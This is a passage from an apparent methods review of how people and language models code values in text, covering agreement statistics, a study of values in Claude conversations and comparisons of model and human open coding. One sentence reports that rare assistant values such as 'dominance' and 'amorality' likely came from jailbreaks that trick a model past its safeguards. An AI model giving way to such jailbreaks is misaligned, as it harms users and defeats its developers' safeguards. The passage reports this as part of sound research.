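Other studies don't let coders answer "none". Chetvergov, Ukolov and colleagues (2026), in *Which Values Do LLMs Confuse?*, gave twelve people a short guide to Schwartz's ten values and had two of them code each of 1,000 Russian texts. Coders had to choose exactly one value per text. The two coders chose the same value for 62.4% of the texts, with a kappa of 0.582.

### Moral foundations in social media posts

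Much of the other work on values in text uses moral foundations theory, which the psychologist Jonathan Haidt and his colleagues developed. The theory sorts moral concerns into five pairs of virtues and vices: care and harm, fairness and cheating, loyalty and betrayal, authority and subversion, and purity and degradation. It does not include values such as ambition and pleasure.

The Moral Foundations Twitter Corpus applies this list to 35,108 tweets on seven topics. Three to eight of the 23 trained coders coded each tweet, marking the virtues and vices they saw or labelling it "non-moral". Later corpora extended this kind of coding to Reddit and the Chinese platform Weibo.

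Ren, Mitchell and Roughan (2026), in *Learning Moral Diversity*, calculated alpha for each foundation in the Twitter corpus. Agreement was low to moderate, and clearly lower for authority, loyalty and purity than for fairness and care. They concluded that the first three are more subjective, but those three are also the rarest, and rarity alone tends to lower alpha. Coders saw each of them in 9% to 14% of cases, compared with 19% for fairness and 20% for care.

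A list of five foundations is no easier to apply than one of 54 values if the foundations are vague. Kiesel and colleagues cite an earlier project that labelled arguments with the five foundations and also had low agreement, which they attribute to this vagueness.

### Why coders disagree, and what training changes

People seldom name the values behind what they say. Kiesel and colleagues cite the argument that anyone who commits a crime should be prosecuted, even if they felt forced to do it. It mentions no value, but a coder could connect it with having a safe country or with behaving properly. In such cases, *The Moral Foundations Weibo Corpus* (2024) separates uncertainty about which foundation an expression belongs to from uncertainty about what moral meaning, if any, the author intended.

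Scharfbillig and colleagues trained their coders to prioritize what a text states over what it implies, and to look for one dominant value in ambiguous passages. Rules like these can raise agreement by narrowing what coders count as a value. A study meant to include values that an assistant shows without stating them would lose much of its material under these rules.

Practice on difficult examples should help coders tell neighbouring values apart, and Kiesel and colleagues suggest training future coders on the arguments that caused the most disagreement. Coders also confuse some values that are not neighbours. When a news article said that a change to driver testing would provide more qualified drivers to get children to school safely, one expert coded concern for others' welfare (universalism) and another coded societal security. Both readings are reasonable, and a sharper definition of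 either value would not rule out the other reading.

Unclear rules are the easiest problem to fix. An earlier version of the Touché23 paper (Mirzakhmedova, Kiesel and colleagues, 2023) reports that the conclusions of the religious and newspaper arguments often mentioned values, which confused some workers. The labels were supposed to describe the premise, so one more sentence in the instructions might have prevented the confusion.

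The overall benefit of training is harder to establish, because none of these projects measured agreement both before and after it. Scharfbillig and colleagues cite a finding that experts' alpha is about 0.10 to 0.11 higher than non-experts', a difference they call modest. In their own project, alpha stayed fairly stable within each language team throughout the campaign, despite the regular meetings and the growing guide. The initial training may have provided most of the benefit that training could.

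Coders' own outlooks matter most when the question calls for an opinion. In *That is Unacceptable* (2025), a study of "canceling", coders reached an alpha of 0.501 on the stance of a text but only 0.222 on moral acceptability. It helps to ask coders what a message expresses rather than what they think of it. Scharfbillig and colleagues found only weak and unsystematic links between their coders' personal value priorities and the labels the coders assigned. Those coders were all researchers trained to apply a single theory, so the result may not hold for other coders.

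A panel with a mix of ages and genders would not necessarily include a mix of moral outlooks. *That is Unacceptable* gave its coders a moral foundations questionnaire and found no significant relationship between their scores and their age or gender. Every coder of the argument datasets had a Western background, and Kiesel and colleagues warn that such coders may misread the values implied in texts from other cultures. A misreading shared by all the coders would not lower alpha.

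### Noise or information

Researchers dispute what to do with the disagreement that remains. Many treat it as noise, and some of it plainly is, since a worker with three seconds per value will overlook some values and might answer differently the next day. *Noise Audits Improve Moral Foundation Classification* argues that noisy labels make classifiers trained on them worse at recognising moral foundations, and proposes two measures for finding the noise. One is the entropy of a text's labels, which is zero when all coders agree and highest when they are evenly split. The other is the silhouette coefficient, which compares a text's similarity to texts with the same label against its similarity to texts with a different label.

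Researchers who count values have a further reason to remove disagreement, because the counts otherwise depend partly on who did the coding. Both argument datasets therefore combine the workers' answers into one set of labels, using a statistical procedure that gives more weight to workers who appear more reliable. Scharfbillig and colleagues had senior experts settle disagreements by consulting the guide and earlier decisions, but acknowledge that this may favour the experts' own readings.

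The opposing view, taken by *The Moral Foundations Weibo Corpus*, is that many moral texts have no single correct label. The paper says that coders need training in shared rules of thumb, but "without fabricating agreement". It treats the degree of consensus as a finding, because closer agreement makes it more certain that a text is strongly associated with a moral foundation. A majority vote discards this information, since a tweet that three of four coders link to loyalty gets the same label as one that all four link to loyalty.

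Ren and colleagues tested whether the disagreement in the Twitter corpus has a pattern. They trained a classifier based on BERT, an older language model, to predict the label each coder had given. One version received only the tweet, and its average F1 was 62.6 out of 100. A second version also received the coder's identity and learned each person's tendency to mark a virtue, a vice or neither, which raised F1 to 66.8. A third version could weight the same features of a tweet differently for each coder, and its F1 was 72.8. Purity improved most, from 56.3 to 72.9, and fairness least, from 69.7 to 74.9.

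Knowing who the coders were would not have helped if they had disagreed only through random slips, so the improvement is good evidence that much of their disagreement is systematic. It is weaker evidence that they had different moral perspectives, because someone who misunderstood the instructions and labelled every mention of police as "authority" would be just as predictable. Some groups of coders also never labelled the same tweets, so part of the improvement may come from differences in what they read.

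Asking coders to review the labels they disagree on would help to separate slips from real ambiguity. When the assistant tells the payroll clerk that only she can decide what the job is worth, one coder may see respect for autonomy and another a way of avoiding the question. If one of them withdraws the label, it was a slip, and correcting it loses nothing. If both can point to words that support their reading, a single label hides a real ambiguity. Researchers can make this check only if they keep each coder's original labels, which is worth doing even when they publish one final label per text.

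### Comparing the figures

| Texts | Codes | Coders | Task | Agreement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5,270 arguments | 54 | 27 selected crowdworkers | Answer yes or no for every value | Alpha 0.49 |
| 4,780 further arguments | 54 | 13 of the same workers | Answer yes or no for every value | Alpha 0.41 |
| 2,648 news articles and manifesto excerpts | 19 | 66 values researchers | Highlight a passage and name its value | Alpha 0.486 |
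| The same articles and excerpts | 10 | The same researchers | Same labels, merged afterwards | Alpha 0.546 |
| 1,000 short Russian texts | 10 | 12 people with a short guide | Choose exactly one value | Kappa 0.582 |

The figures for 19 and 10 values can be compared directly because both come from the same labels. The two argument figures are roughly comparable, since they come from the same codebook and interface but different texts.

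Agreement was 0.49 among crowdworkers and 0.486 among experts, but only the crowdworkers' figure counts values that one person saw and another missed. The experts also read whole articles in nine languages, while the crowdworkers read arguments of a sentence or two in English. The similar figures therefore don't show that expertise makes no difference.

The Russian figure is probably too high to serve as a benchmark for ordinary text. Chetvergov and colleagues kept only the texts that two language models had labelled the same way, about a third of those both had coded, and then took the 100 highest-scoring texts for each value. This selection would have removed many of the ambiguous texts that people disagree on.

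## Open coding by a model: the 3,307 values found in Claude conversations

Huang and colleagues had Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a 2024 model now several generations old, read conversations between users and Claude and name whatever values it found. Unlike the coders in the argument and news projects, it had no list of values to choose from. The result was 3,307 values for the assistant and 2,483 for the users.

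### Choosing the conversations

The team started with a random sample of 700,000 conversations from the free and Pro versions of Claude.ai in one week of February 2025. Claude 3.5 Sonnet was the assistant in 91% of them, so the model doing the coding was usually labelling its own replies or those of a closely related model.

Many requests leave an assistant little room to express values. To filter these out, a smaller model, Claude 3.5 Haiku, rated how much subjective judgement each conversation required.

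| Level | What it covers | Examples in the prompt |
|---|---|---|
| 1, purely objective | Questions with a definitive answer | The capital of France; compound interest on $1,000 |
| 2, mostly objective | Established knowledge that needs some adapting | How photosynthesis works; debugging a function |
| 3, mostly subjective | Requests that depend on the user's circumstances, though good practice exists | A workout routine; a marketing strategy |
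| 4, purely subjective | Questions with no correct answer | Becoming a vegetarian; changing careers |

The team kept only conversations rated level 3 or 4, which left 308,210, or 44% of the sample. The payroll clerk's question would be at level 4. Reviewers checked 90 of the ratings and judged 97.8% to be on the correct side of the cutoff between levels 2 and 3, and 94.4% to be at exactly the right level.

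The filter selects for judgement, which isn't quite the same as values. "How should I architect this application?" counts as level 3, although Huang and colleagues acknowledge that choices in software design often reflect only technical preferences. The filter also drops factual questions where an assistant might still show a value, for example by adding a safety warning to an answer about drug doses. The study's percentages are therefore shares of the subjective conversations, and would be different across all of Claude's conversations.

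### The instructions to the coder

The prompt for the assistant's values lists four things to look for. The first is the assistant endorsing the user's values and helping to achieve them. The clerk says her job is safe, so advising her to ask for part-time hours, which would keep some of her pay, could count as "financial security". The second is values that the assistant promotes through its own choices and framing, especially where it has discretion, such as opening with the remark that only she can decide. The third is considerations that the user hadn't mentioned, such as her savings. The fourth is the values implied when the assistant reframes or redirects the request, as it did when the clerk asked whether to quit and it steered her towards a trial.

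The model then writes two or three sentences of reasoning, followed by a list of values in one to four words each, or "none". The reasoning comes first so that the labels can draw on it.

Under the first instruction, a value the user brings to the conversation also counts as the assistant's if the assistant helps with it. Huang and colleagues report that the same value appeared on both sides in about 20% of conversations where Claude supported a user's values, but in only 1.2% of those where it strongly resisted them. Some of this difference follows from the prompt, because an assistant that refuses to help with a value doesn't get the label for it.

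For users, a separate prompt applied the stricter privacy rule and covered only stated values, since an inferred value is a guess about a real person's beliefs. A third prompt classified the assistant's response to the user's values as one of seven types, from strong support to strong resistance, with a category for conversations where the user expressed no values. This prompt included values that the user "expresses or strongly implies". User values appeared in 64.3% of conversations under this prompt and in 45.1% of the same conversations under the stricter one. The wording about implied values probably explains much of the 19-percentage-point gap.

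The procedure also omits a central part of open coding as Glaser described it, which is comparing each new passage with earlier ones under the same code. The prompt contains a single conversation and no earlier labels, so nothing in it keeps the wording of labels consistent across conversations.

### The forex conversation

The conversations in the study are private, but Huang and colleagues ran the same prompts on a few public conversations from WildChat and published the output. These include the one about whether currency trading is haram (forbidden in Islam). The assistant says that it shouldn't take a position on a religious matter but can provide information to help the user reach a conclusion. It then describes the views of scholars who forbid such trading as speculation and of those who allow it under certain conditions, and recommends asking a qualified scholar.

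The user then insists that forex is haram and asks for a trustworthy text that could pass as human-written. The assistant again declines to give an opinion and repeats both views.

| What the prompt asked for | Claude's answer |
|---|---|
| The assistant's values, stated or shown | Epistemic humility, religious respect, neutrality, deference to expertise |
| The assistant's stated values | Epistemic humility, deference to expertise |
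| The user's stated values | Religious conviction, Islamic law adherence |
| Response type | Neutral acknowledgement |

The coder's reasoning links "epistemic humility" to the assistant's refusal to make definitive religious claims, and "neutrality" to its presentation of several perspectives. All four labels are reasonable, but "user autonomy" is missing. A person might well have added it, because the assistant also told the user to reach a conclusion independently.

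The prompt for stated values gives a shorter list because it excludes values that the assistant shows but doesn't state. It also excludes ordinary politeness and professionalism, technical help, and values in text that the assistant edits or has to write to follow instructions. Leaving out "neutrality" here is debatable, since the assistant said it shouldn't take a position.

In the full sample, the choice between these two prompts changes which values look typical of Claude. With the broad prompt, the most common labels describe good service, such as "helpfulness" and "professionalism". Huang and colleagues found that ethical and intellectual values, including "intellectual honesty" (2.6%), "harm prevention" (0.9%) and "epistemic humility" (0.8%), were much more prominent among stated values. Claude also stated its values more often when it resisted or reframed what a user wanted.

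In the forex example, the response type "neutral acknowledgement" is harder to defend than the values. The label makes sense in ordinary language, but the prompt's definition of "strong resistance" includes any case in which the assistant declines to answer at any point, and this assistant declined twice.

### Coding conversations that nobody reads

The team ran the prompts through Clio, Anthropic's system for studying how people use Claude, instead of reading the conversations in its sample. Tamkin, McCain and colleagues (2024), in *Clio*, describe four layers of privacy protection. A model first answers a question about each conversation, such as what the user wants, and leaves out names and other private details. The system then groups similar answers and discards any group that comes from too few conversations or accounts. Next, a model writes a title and summary for each remaining group,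 again without private details. Finally, a model removes any group whose summary still contains private information. Researchers see the groups and their sizes, but only a few authorised staff can open the conversations behind them.

Tamkin and colleagues tested these layers on 5,000 conversations, using a Claude-based auditor to look for details that could identify a person or small group. It found such details in about 10% of the raw conversations, 1.5% of the individual summaries and none of the group summaries. According to Anthropic's *Appendix to "Enabling independent research on how people use Claude"* (2026), privacy specialists at Imperial College London later spent two weeks trying to identify users from the system's output and failed, although they linked one group to a popular open-source project. *CLIOPATRA* (2026) examines whether attackers could extract private information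 from such summaries.

Huang and colleagues dropped any label that appeared in only one or a few conversations, so the list of 3,307 values leaves out the rarest ones.

The researchers also couldn't go back to the text to see what a label meant. The most common user value was "authenticity", at 3.8%. For context, Huang and colleagues looked up the tasks in which the label appeared most often, which were marketing content, fiction and career materials such as job applications. For many of these users, "authenticity" may have meant text that didn't sound fake rather than being true to themselves.

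They had to make a similar inference about "financial gain", a user value that Claude tended to resist. They suggest these users were often talking about gambling, because "responsible gambling" was common among Claude's own values in conversations with mild resistance. A few rare labels for the assistant, such as "dominance" and "amorality", conflicted with Claude's training. Huang and colleagues think the most likely explanation is jailbreaks, in which users trick a model into ignoring its safeguards. All three interpretations are plausible, but a human open coder could have checked them by rereading a few conversations.

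### The list of values

The model found an average of 4.0 assistant values per conversation, or more than 1.2 million labels in total. A few labels were very common. The table shows the top five in the main sample and their shares in two later samples of conversations with other Claude models.

| Assistant value | Main sample | Claude 3.7 Sonnet | Claude 3 Opus |
|---|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness | 23.4% | 22.3% | 10.5% |
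| Professionalism | 22.9% | 21.5% | 16.3% |
| Transparency | 17.4% | 15.0% | 8.0% |
| Clarity | 16.6% | 17.0% | 9.0% |
| Thoroughness | 14.3% | 14.2% | 7.2% |

These are shares of conversations. Most conversations have several labels, so the same five labels have a lower combined share of all label occurrences, nearly 24%. The main sample and the Claude 3.7 Sonnet sample match closely, which shows that the method gives stable totals for common labels across hundreds of thousands of conversations. The labels could still be wrong, because any consistent error by the coding model would appear in both samples.

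Three-quarters of the values each occurred less than 0.04% of the time. If this is a share of conversations, like the percentages in the table, each of these values appeared in fewer than about 125 conversations. Huang and colleagues give "filial piety", "national security" and "architectural clarity" as examples. Some of this variety comes from the range of topics people discuss with Claude. For instance, "patient autonomy" and "learner autonomy" belong to different settings, and a list of ten or nineteen values would merge them.

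The list of 3,307 values contains near-synonyms because the model could use any wording for each value. "Technical excellence", "technical competence" and "technical precision" are separate entries, as are "precision" and "accuracy". There are therefore 3,307 labels but fewer distinct values. Huang and colleagues later grouped the labels into broader categories.

Each percentage shows how often the coder chose a label, and it chose only about four per conversation. It chose "helpfulness" in 23.4% of conversations, but Claude was surely trying to be helpful in more than that. In the others, the coder may have used "technical competence" or "thoroughness" for much the same behaviour. Huang and colleagues warn that Claude may be inclined to find helpfulness because its training emphasised it, though they add that familiarity with Claude's principles may also make the coding more accurate. They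 did not run another developer's model on the same conversations, which would have helped to separate these effects.

Anthropic now warns researchers that if a question forces Claude to judge every conversation, it will do so however weak the evidence, and recommends an explicit option for "nothing notable". The values prompt had such an option, "none", but the coder rarely used it because the prompt defined a value so broadly. The coder found four values even in the exchange about shorter product titles.

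### The human check

Six reviewers checked the labels for 80 conversations that users had submitted as feedback for research. Open coding has no single correct answer, so Huang and colleagues told the reviewers to think of the values they would have named themselves and check whether the model's list covered them well, and whether its reasoning read too much into the conversation or missed too much.

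| Output | Accepted | Conversations, out of 80 |
|---|---|---|
| Assistant values | 98.8% | 79 |
| Stated assistant values | 98.8% | 79 |
| User values | 93.8% | 75 |
| Response type | 90.0% | 72 |

Reviewers judged whether the model's lists were acceptable, and the 98.8% acceptance rate is good evidence that the model rarely produced a list that a person would reject after reading the conversation. Random or careless labelling would not have passed. The review covered only 80 conversations, but the exact 95% confidence interval still runs from about 93% to nearly 100%.

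The 79 matches out of 80 are not evidence that people would have written the same labels, because the reviewers saw the model's answer and reasoning. Trained coders who work from a shared list of values reach an alpha of only about 0.4 to 0.6, so 79 matches would be very surprising if the reviewers had coded blind. Schroeder and colleagues found that people accept far more of a model's labels once they have seen them. The reviewers thought of their own values first, which should reduce this effect. If they had also written those values down, the team could have reported a blind comparison with little extra work.

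The reviewers also judged each list as a whole. A list with three good labels and one doubtful one could pass, as could the forex list without "user autonomy". The 98.8% therefore doesn't measure the accuracy of individual labels, let alone of any particular value. At 4.0 values per conversation, 80 conversations would contain about 320 labels, mostly common ones. A value that appears in 0.04% of conversations would turn up in about one in thirty samples of this size. The check therefore provides almost no information about the thousands of rare values that make up most of the list.

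The 80 conversations were also not a random sample of the 308,210. People probably send feedback more often when a reply is unusually good or bad, and such replies may be easier to code than routine ones.

Huang and colleagues list the lack of inter-rater reliability testing as a limitation. The task therefore has no human benchmark, and we can't tell whether a second reviewer would have accepted the same lists. Earlier checks of Clio don't replace this testing. Tamkin and colleagues had people review the summaries of 200 conversations and found 96% of them accurate, but those summaries covered what each conversation was about. Anthropic has since advised against citing the 2024 accuracy figures for questions that ask Claude to judge a model's behaviour.

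The acceptance rate may be lower for user values because that prompt asked for less guesswork, and a stricter rule makes errors easier to see. A reviewer can point out that a user never stated a value, while it is harder to prove that an assistant did not show one.

### Where the reviewers had trouble

Huang and colleagues describe three difficulties from the review, one of which was how to treat ordinary helpfulness. Developers train assistants to be helpful, professional and enthusiastic, so reviewers found it hard to say when a reply went beyond what anyone would expect. The prompt for the assistant's values has no rule about this, so a coder could reasonably write "helpfulness" for every successful reply or only for exceptional ones. Because these labels are so common, the choice could change the ranking of the whole list.

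The most disagreement was over how strongly the assistant supported the user's values. The prompt distinguishes strong support, in which the assistant "enthusiastically reinforces" those values, from mild support, in which it works within them. This distinction is harder to draw when the assistant has been trained to be enthusiastic. Conversations with subtle or mixed signals were even harder to code, because the coder had to choose one response type for the whole exchange.

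The remaining difficulty was text that the assistant wrote on request. When a user asked for a social media post in favour of a cause, the model often coded the conversation as strong support, even though the assistant's task was to make the user's case as persuasively as possible. The published figure of 28.2% for strong support is therefore probably too high. The coded values can also reflect the request, as with devotion in a prayer that a user asked for. The prompt for stated values has a rule to ignore values that the assistant had to include to follow the user's directions, but the broad prompt does not.

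Comparisons between models may also be affected. Huang and colleagues describe Claude 3 Opus as more "values-laden" than the Sonnet models, partly because it strongly supported users' values in 43.8% of conversations, compared with 27.8% for Claude 3.5 Sonnet. But academic papers and stories were the two most common tasks for Opus, together about a third of the total, and such text often expresses many values. Within creative writing, Opus still showed strong support more often (58.7%, against 40.2% in the main sample). In software development, which involves much less text of this kind, it did so slightly less often (10.2% against 12.5%). Some of the difference may therefore come from what people asked Opus to write.

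### The same prompt on other data

Other researchers can reuse the published prompts on any collection of conversations. Arora, Schluter and colleagues (2026), in *How Value Induction Reshapes LLM Behaviour*, studied the effects of training a model to express a particular value. To find example replies that express each value, they ran the prompt for the assistant's values on four public datasets in which each request has two replies, one marked as better. They used Mistral-Instruct-v0.3, an openly available model, instead of Claude, and picked 15 values from the output, including honesty, privacy and deception.

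Their human check was more demanding. For each value, they took 100 replies that the model had labelled with it. Three annotators saw each reply with the model's label and three distractors, and could choose any number of the four labels or none. For 77% of the replies on average, at least one annotator chose the model's label.

Agreement with the model's labels varied widely between values. At least one of the three annotators saw the value in 99% of the replies that the model had labelled "violence", 97% of those labelled "deception" and 84% of those labelled "honesty", but in 54% for "curiosity" and 38% for "empathy". Arora and colleagues attribute the low figure for empathy to its being a default in assistants' replies, much like the ordinary helpfulness that the reviewers of Claude's conversations had trouble with. Annotators often confused curiosity with engagement, which can also take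 the form of a follow-up question.

The annotators also often disagreed with one another. For 46% of the replies, the three had no answer in common. Arora and colleagues also report that all three annotators chose the model's label 77% of the time, but that figure excludes those replies. If they count as failures, all three confirmed the label for only about four in ten replies.

The gap between 77% and 98.8% doesn't measure how much an acceptance review overstates a model's accuracy, because the texts and annotators also differed, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet was a stronger model than the one from Mistral. Unlike the review of Claude's conversations, the check of the Mistral model's labels shows which labels people recognise and which they don't. But it can't show how many empathetic or honest replies the model missed, because the annotators saw only replies that the model had already labelled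 with the value in question.

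## How reliable open coding by models is

The reviewers who checked Claude's labels judged lists they were shown. To find out whether a model identifies the same things in a text as people do, researchers have to let both code it separately and compare the results. Several teams have done this, mostly with interviews, chat messages and survey answers. They first had to work out how to compare labels that the coders had made up themselves.

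### Matching codes by meaning

Kappa and alpha work when coders choose from the same codes. In open coding, they can count a difference in wording as disagreement, because a coder who doesn't write "neutrality" may have called it something else.

In the conversation about currency trading, Claude listed "epistemic humility", "religious respect", "neutrality" and "deference to expertise". Suppose a person who hasn't seen this list writes "impartiality", "trust in scholars" and "user autonomy". If we treat the seven labels as a codebook, the coders disagree on every one and kappa is −0.96. If we add the thousands of possible labels that neither of them used, kappa is about zero, as in the example with 339 codes. Both results depend on which labels we count, so we can learn little about the coding from them.

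A better method is to match the labels by meaning first. "Neutrality" and "impartiality" mean much the same, and both "deference to expertise" and "trust in scholars" describe the advice to ask a scholar. With these two matches, the lists contain five distinct values, so the Jaccard index is now 2/5. Coverage of the person's list is 2/3. A more lenient judge might also match "epistemic humility" with "user autonomy", since both describe the assistant's refusal to settle the question for the user.

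| Matching rule | Matches | Overlap | Coverage of the person's list | Model labels without a match |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same words | 0 | 0 of 7 | 0 of 3 | 4 |
| Same meaning | 2 | 2 of 5 | 2 of 3 | 2 |
| Related meaning | 3 | 3 of 4 | 3 of 3 | 1 |

Coverage of the same two lists can therefore be anything from 0% to 100%, and a published figure means little without the matching rule.

Researchers usually use software to match long lists of labels. The software turns each label into an embedding, a series of numbers that is similar for labels with similar meanings, and counts two labels as a match if their similarity passes a threshold. *Position* (2025), a paper on analysing clinical transcripts, notes that one model theme may correspond to several human themes. It recommends reporting coverage at a stated threshold, along with how similar the model's themes are to one another and what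 share of them match no human theme. *Development and Benchmarking of a Blended Human-AI Qualitative Research Assistant* (2025) instead pairs codes one to one, using an algorithm that looks for the best overall pairing. This prevents a vague label such as "ethics" from matching everything on a person's list, but it lowers the score of a model that splits one human code into two reasonable ones.

The adjusted Rand index compares how two coders group texts, without matching their labels. For every pair of texts, it checks whether the coders agree on putting the two in the same group or in different groups. Like kappa, it corrects for chance, with 0 for random grouping and 1 for identical grouping. If a person codes ten replies as "prudence" and a model codes the same ten as "financial caution", the index counts this as full agreement. It would do the same if the model coded them as "humour".

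None of these measures shows whether a label that only the model wrote is a discovery or a mistake, so someone has to judge it against the text.

### How far two people's lists overlap

Comparing the open codes of two people gives a human benchmark for models, but few studies report one. *Optimizing Generative AI's Accuracy and Transparency in Inductive Thematic Analysis* (2025) does. Two researchers independently coded the same material on careers and migration, and wrote 69 and 102 codes. A third reviewer judged 67 of these to be similar, such as one coder's "Factors leading to Migration" and the other's "Factors influencing Migration".

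The two lists overlapped by about 63%. The longer list covered 97% of the shorter one, but the shorter one covered only 66% of the longer. A model that writes many codes will have the same advantage over a person who writes few, so a comparison between them should report coverage in both directions.

*How do practitioners gain confidence in assurance cases?* (2024), an interview study about safety arguments, calculated the overlap between analysts' codes for each transcript line before and after the analysts met. As with kappa, only the overlap from before the meeting can serve as a benchmark.

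### Codes for single quotations

Parfenova and colleagues tested six small open models, including Llama 3 and Mistral 7B, which are now several generations old. They collected 600 quotations from social science studies, each with a code that three to five people had agreed on after discussion, and added 400 online reviews coded by sociologists. They kept 100 of the 1,000 examples for testing.

The agreed code for the sentence "I can ask the voice assistant what the weather is like" was "weather". Models wrote codes such as "weather forecast", and experts wrote "functional usage", "device feature" and "voice command". The models score far higher than the experts on this sentence if the measure is shared words. Over the whole test set, the best model scored only 0.25 for shared words and 0.77 on BERTScore, which compares embeddings. A BERTScore of 0.77 doesn't mean that 77% of the codes were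 right, because even unrelated phrases tend to score well above zero. The models scored 0.67 to 0.71 on BERTScore with no examples in the prompt.

Three experts also coded 15 of the sentences. They then rated the models' codes, one another's codes and the agreed codes from 1 to 5. The models did better on easy sentences and the experts on difficult ones, which were usually longer. The raters sometimes preferred an expert's code to the agreed one, so closeness to the agreed code is an imperfect measure of quality.

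The comparison with the agreed codes also gave the models an advantage, because Parfenova and colleagues had trained five of the six on 900 similar examples and the experts had no such preparation. How useful a code is depends on the research question. "Functional usage" is a poor summary of the sentence about the weather, but it might be more useful than "weather" to a researcher who wants to know what people do with voice assistants.

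### What people and models each miss in a chat

In *Processes Matter* (2025), Chen, Lotsos and colleagues examined the codes that only people or only a model had found. Four people and GPT-4o, a 2024 model, coded 127 chat messages between teachers and the designers of Physics Lab, an app for building physics simulations. The research question was how an online community formed there. GPT-4o coded the messages under several prompts, and the detailed comparison used the two prompts that asked for codes message by message.

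The people wrote 340 codes and the model wrote 522. An algorithm merged codes with similar meanings, and two researchers checked 81 of the merged codes to decide which coders had covered each one. Kappa can be used at this stage because each judgment is yes or no. The algorithm's kappa was 0.78 with one researcher and 0.56 with the other. So matching codes by meaning is itself a coding task, and people also disagree about it.

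Either people or the model, but not both, had covered 57 of the 81 codes. The researchers judged how much each of those 57 would add to the analysis.

| | Found only by people | Found only by the model |
|---|---|---|
| All codes | 17 | 40 |
| Codes that would add substantially | 8 | 12 |
| Of these, based on what a message says | 2 | 11 |
| Of these, based on its role in the conversation | 6 | 1 |

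The model found a larger number of useful codes than people did, but a smaller share of its unique codes were useful (30%, against 47% for people). The last two rows show the sharpest difference. When a designer asked which circuit symbols current textbooks use, the model wrote "consult on educational standards", an idea that could help explain why teachers joined the chat. When a user followed an explanation of circuit diagrams with a request for mechanics experiments, a human coder wrote "topic change without response". That code describes something the user did not do, and a coder has to read the earlier messages to find it.

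Coding values in conversations often requires this second kind of reading, such as noticing that the assistant ignored the payroll clerk's boredom. But the evidence is limited to 20 codes from one chat and the judgement of two researchers.

### Why long lists score well

The same team automated the comparison in *A Computational Method for Measuring “Open Codes” in Qualitative Analysis* (Chen, Lotsos and colleagues, 2024). Their method pools all the coders' labels and merges those with nearly the same wording. A language model then writes a definition for each code, based on its label and the messages under it, and the software merges codes with similar labels and definitions. It repeats this with a looser threshold until no more codes merge.

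Each coder then gets four scores. Coverage is the share of the pool that the coder found, with more weight on codes that several coders found. Overlap is similar but removes the coder's own influence on the pool. Novelty measures the codes that nobody else found, and divergence measures how far the coder's codes differ from everyone else's.

A later version of the experiment used Gemma 3, an open model from 2025, as the coder. To test whether the scores would reveal bad coding, the team told the model to write far too many codes in one condition, and in another gave it an irrelevant conversation instead of the real one.

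| Score | Normal coding | Told to write too many codes | Given the wrong conversation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coverage | 57% | 79% | 36% |
| Overlap | 40% | 58% | 16% |
| Divergence | 65% | 67% | 76% |

The scores showed when a model had read the wrong conversation, but writing too many codes improved coverage and overlap and nearly doubled novelty. Even the model that read the wrong conversation covered 36% of the pool, while the four people in the main experiment averaged between 14% and 24% each.

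The pool of codes favoured the model over the people, even when the model had never seen the chat, because four of the eight coders were Gemma 3 with different prompts, and one of those prompts alone produced 514 codes. Long lists also contain general labels that fit many conversations. A study that reports high coverage should therefore also report how many codes each coder wrote and, ideally, the same model's coverage when it is given the wrong text.

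The merging rule also had a large effect. Merging only identical labels left 1,509 codes in the pool, while the loosest rule left about 860. Coverage also depended on the merging model. One person's coverage was 32% with Gemini 2.5 Pro, which merged more codes, and 20% to 22% with the other three models. The highest-scoring and lowest-scoring coders were the same under all four models, so the scores are safer for ranking coders within a study than for comparing studies. Chen, Lotsos and colleagues recommend checking the codes when a score is unusual, since a coder who diverges from the others may have made an error or noticed something new.

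### A newer model on survey answers

*LLMs for Survey Text Analysis* (Bergmann, Gheorghiu and colleagues, 2026) tested GPT-5.4 on 903 answers from a survey of PhD students in Europe. For each of six open questions, one person wrote codes and, in all but one case, grouped them into themes. GPT-5.4 did both steps separately, and the team compared the groupings using the adjusted Rand index.

| Question | Answers | Agreement on codes | Agreement on themes |
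|---|---|---|---|
| How to make doctoral education more accessible | 266 | 0.44 | No human themes |
| How to improve students' finances | 199 | 0.35 | 0.31 |
| What would most improve well-being | 173 | 0.72 | 0.41 |
| Barriers to mobility or recognition | 146 | 0.79 | 0.65 |
| Personal experience | 64 | 0.51 | 0.64 |
| Anything else | 55 | 0.85 | 0.70 |

Agreement averaged 0.61 for codes and 0.54 for themes. The two questions with the most answers had the lowest agreement on codes, so weighting the questions by their number of answers lowers the average for codes to 0.56. GPT-5.4 grouped many answers as people did, but its agreement with them varied greatly between questions in the same survey.

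Bergmann and colleagues compare these results with a figure of 0.68 for human consistency, which measures how closely each person's themes followed that person's own codes, not agreement between people. Because only one person coded each question, the study has no human benchmark, so we can't tell whether 0.35 on the question about finances is a poor result.

The human coders later reviewed GPT-5.4's coding, and all of them thought it reflected their own categories and supported using the model on more data. One of them had grouped the data so differently that agreement with the model was only 0.35, so the review missed a large difference in coding.

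### Blind ratings of codes and explanations

People can also rate codes without knowing who wrote them, which avoids treating one person's list as correct. In *Designing an Auditable LLM-Supported Workflow for Qualitative Thematic Analysis*, Jeldtoft and Yousef (2026) did this with Danish interviews about family life between the 1950s and 1970s. They used Mistral 7B, a small model from 2024, because they could run it on their own computers and keep the interviews private.

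Two experts rated the codes for five interview excerpts in random order, without knowing which came from the model. On a five-point scale for how well the codes captured the excerpt, the model averaged 3.40 and three human coders averaged 3.13. With only five excerpts, this difference could easily be chance. The gap was larger for explanations of the codes, where the model scored 3.80 and the human coders 2.73. But these ratings measured how clear and adequate the explanations were, and a mediocre code can have a fluent explanation.

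The differences were larger when the model grouped its codes into themes. From 291 excerpts, the model produced 10 themes and a human analyst produced 19. The model's largest theme held 148 codes, about a third of its total, while the analyst's largest held 54, about 14%. One of the model's themes, "Struggles in Education", included the codes "economic hardship" and "limited access to child healthcare", a grouping problem that ratings of individual codes would not have revealed.

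### Failures that recur

One of the most common complaints about models as open coders is that their labels are too generic. In the Physics Lab chat, a designer told a user that mechanics would have to wait until electromagnetism was finished. Human coders labeled this "managing expectations" or "vague on responses to the feature request", while GPT-4o wrote only "future plans" when it received the messages in large chunks. When it coded message by message and used verb phrases, it wrote "manage user expectations". With Gemma 3, coverage was about 60% for the best message-by-message prompt and 17% for prompts that used chunks.

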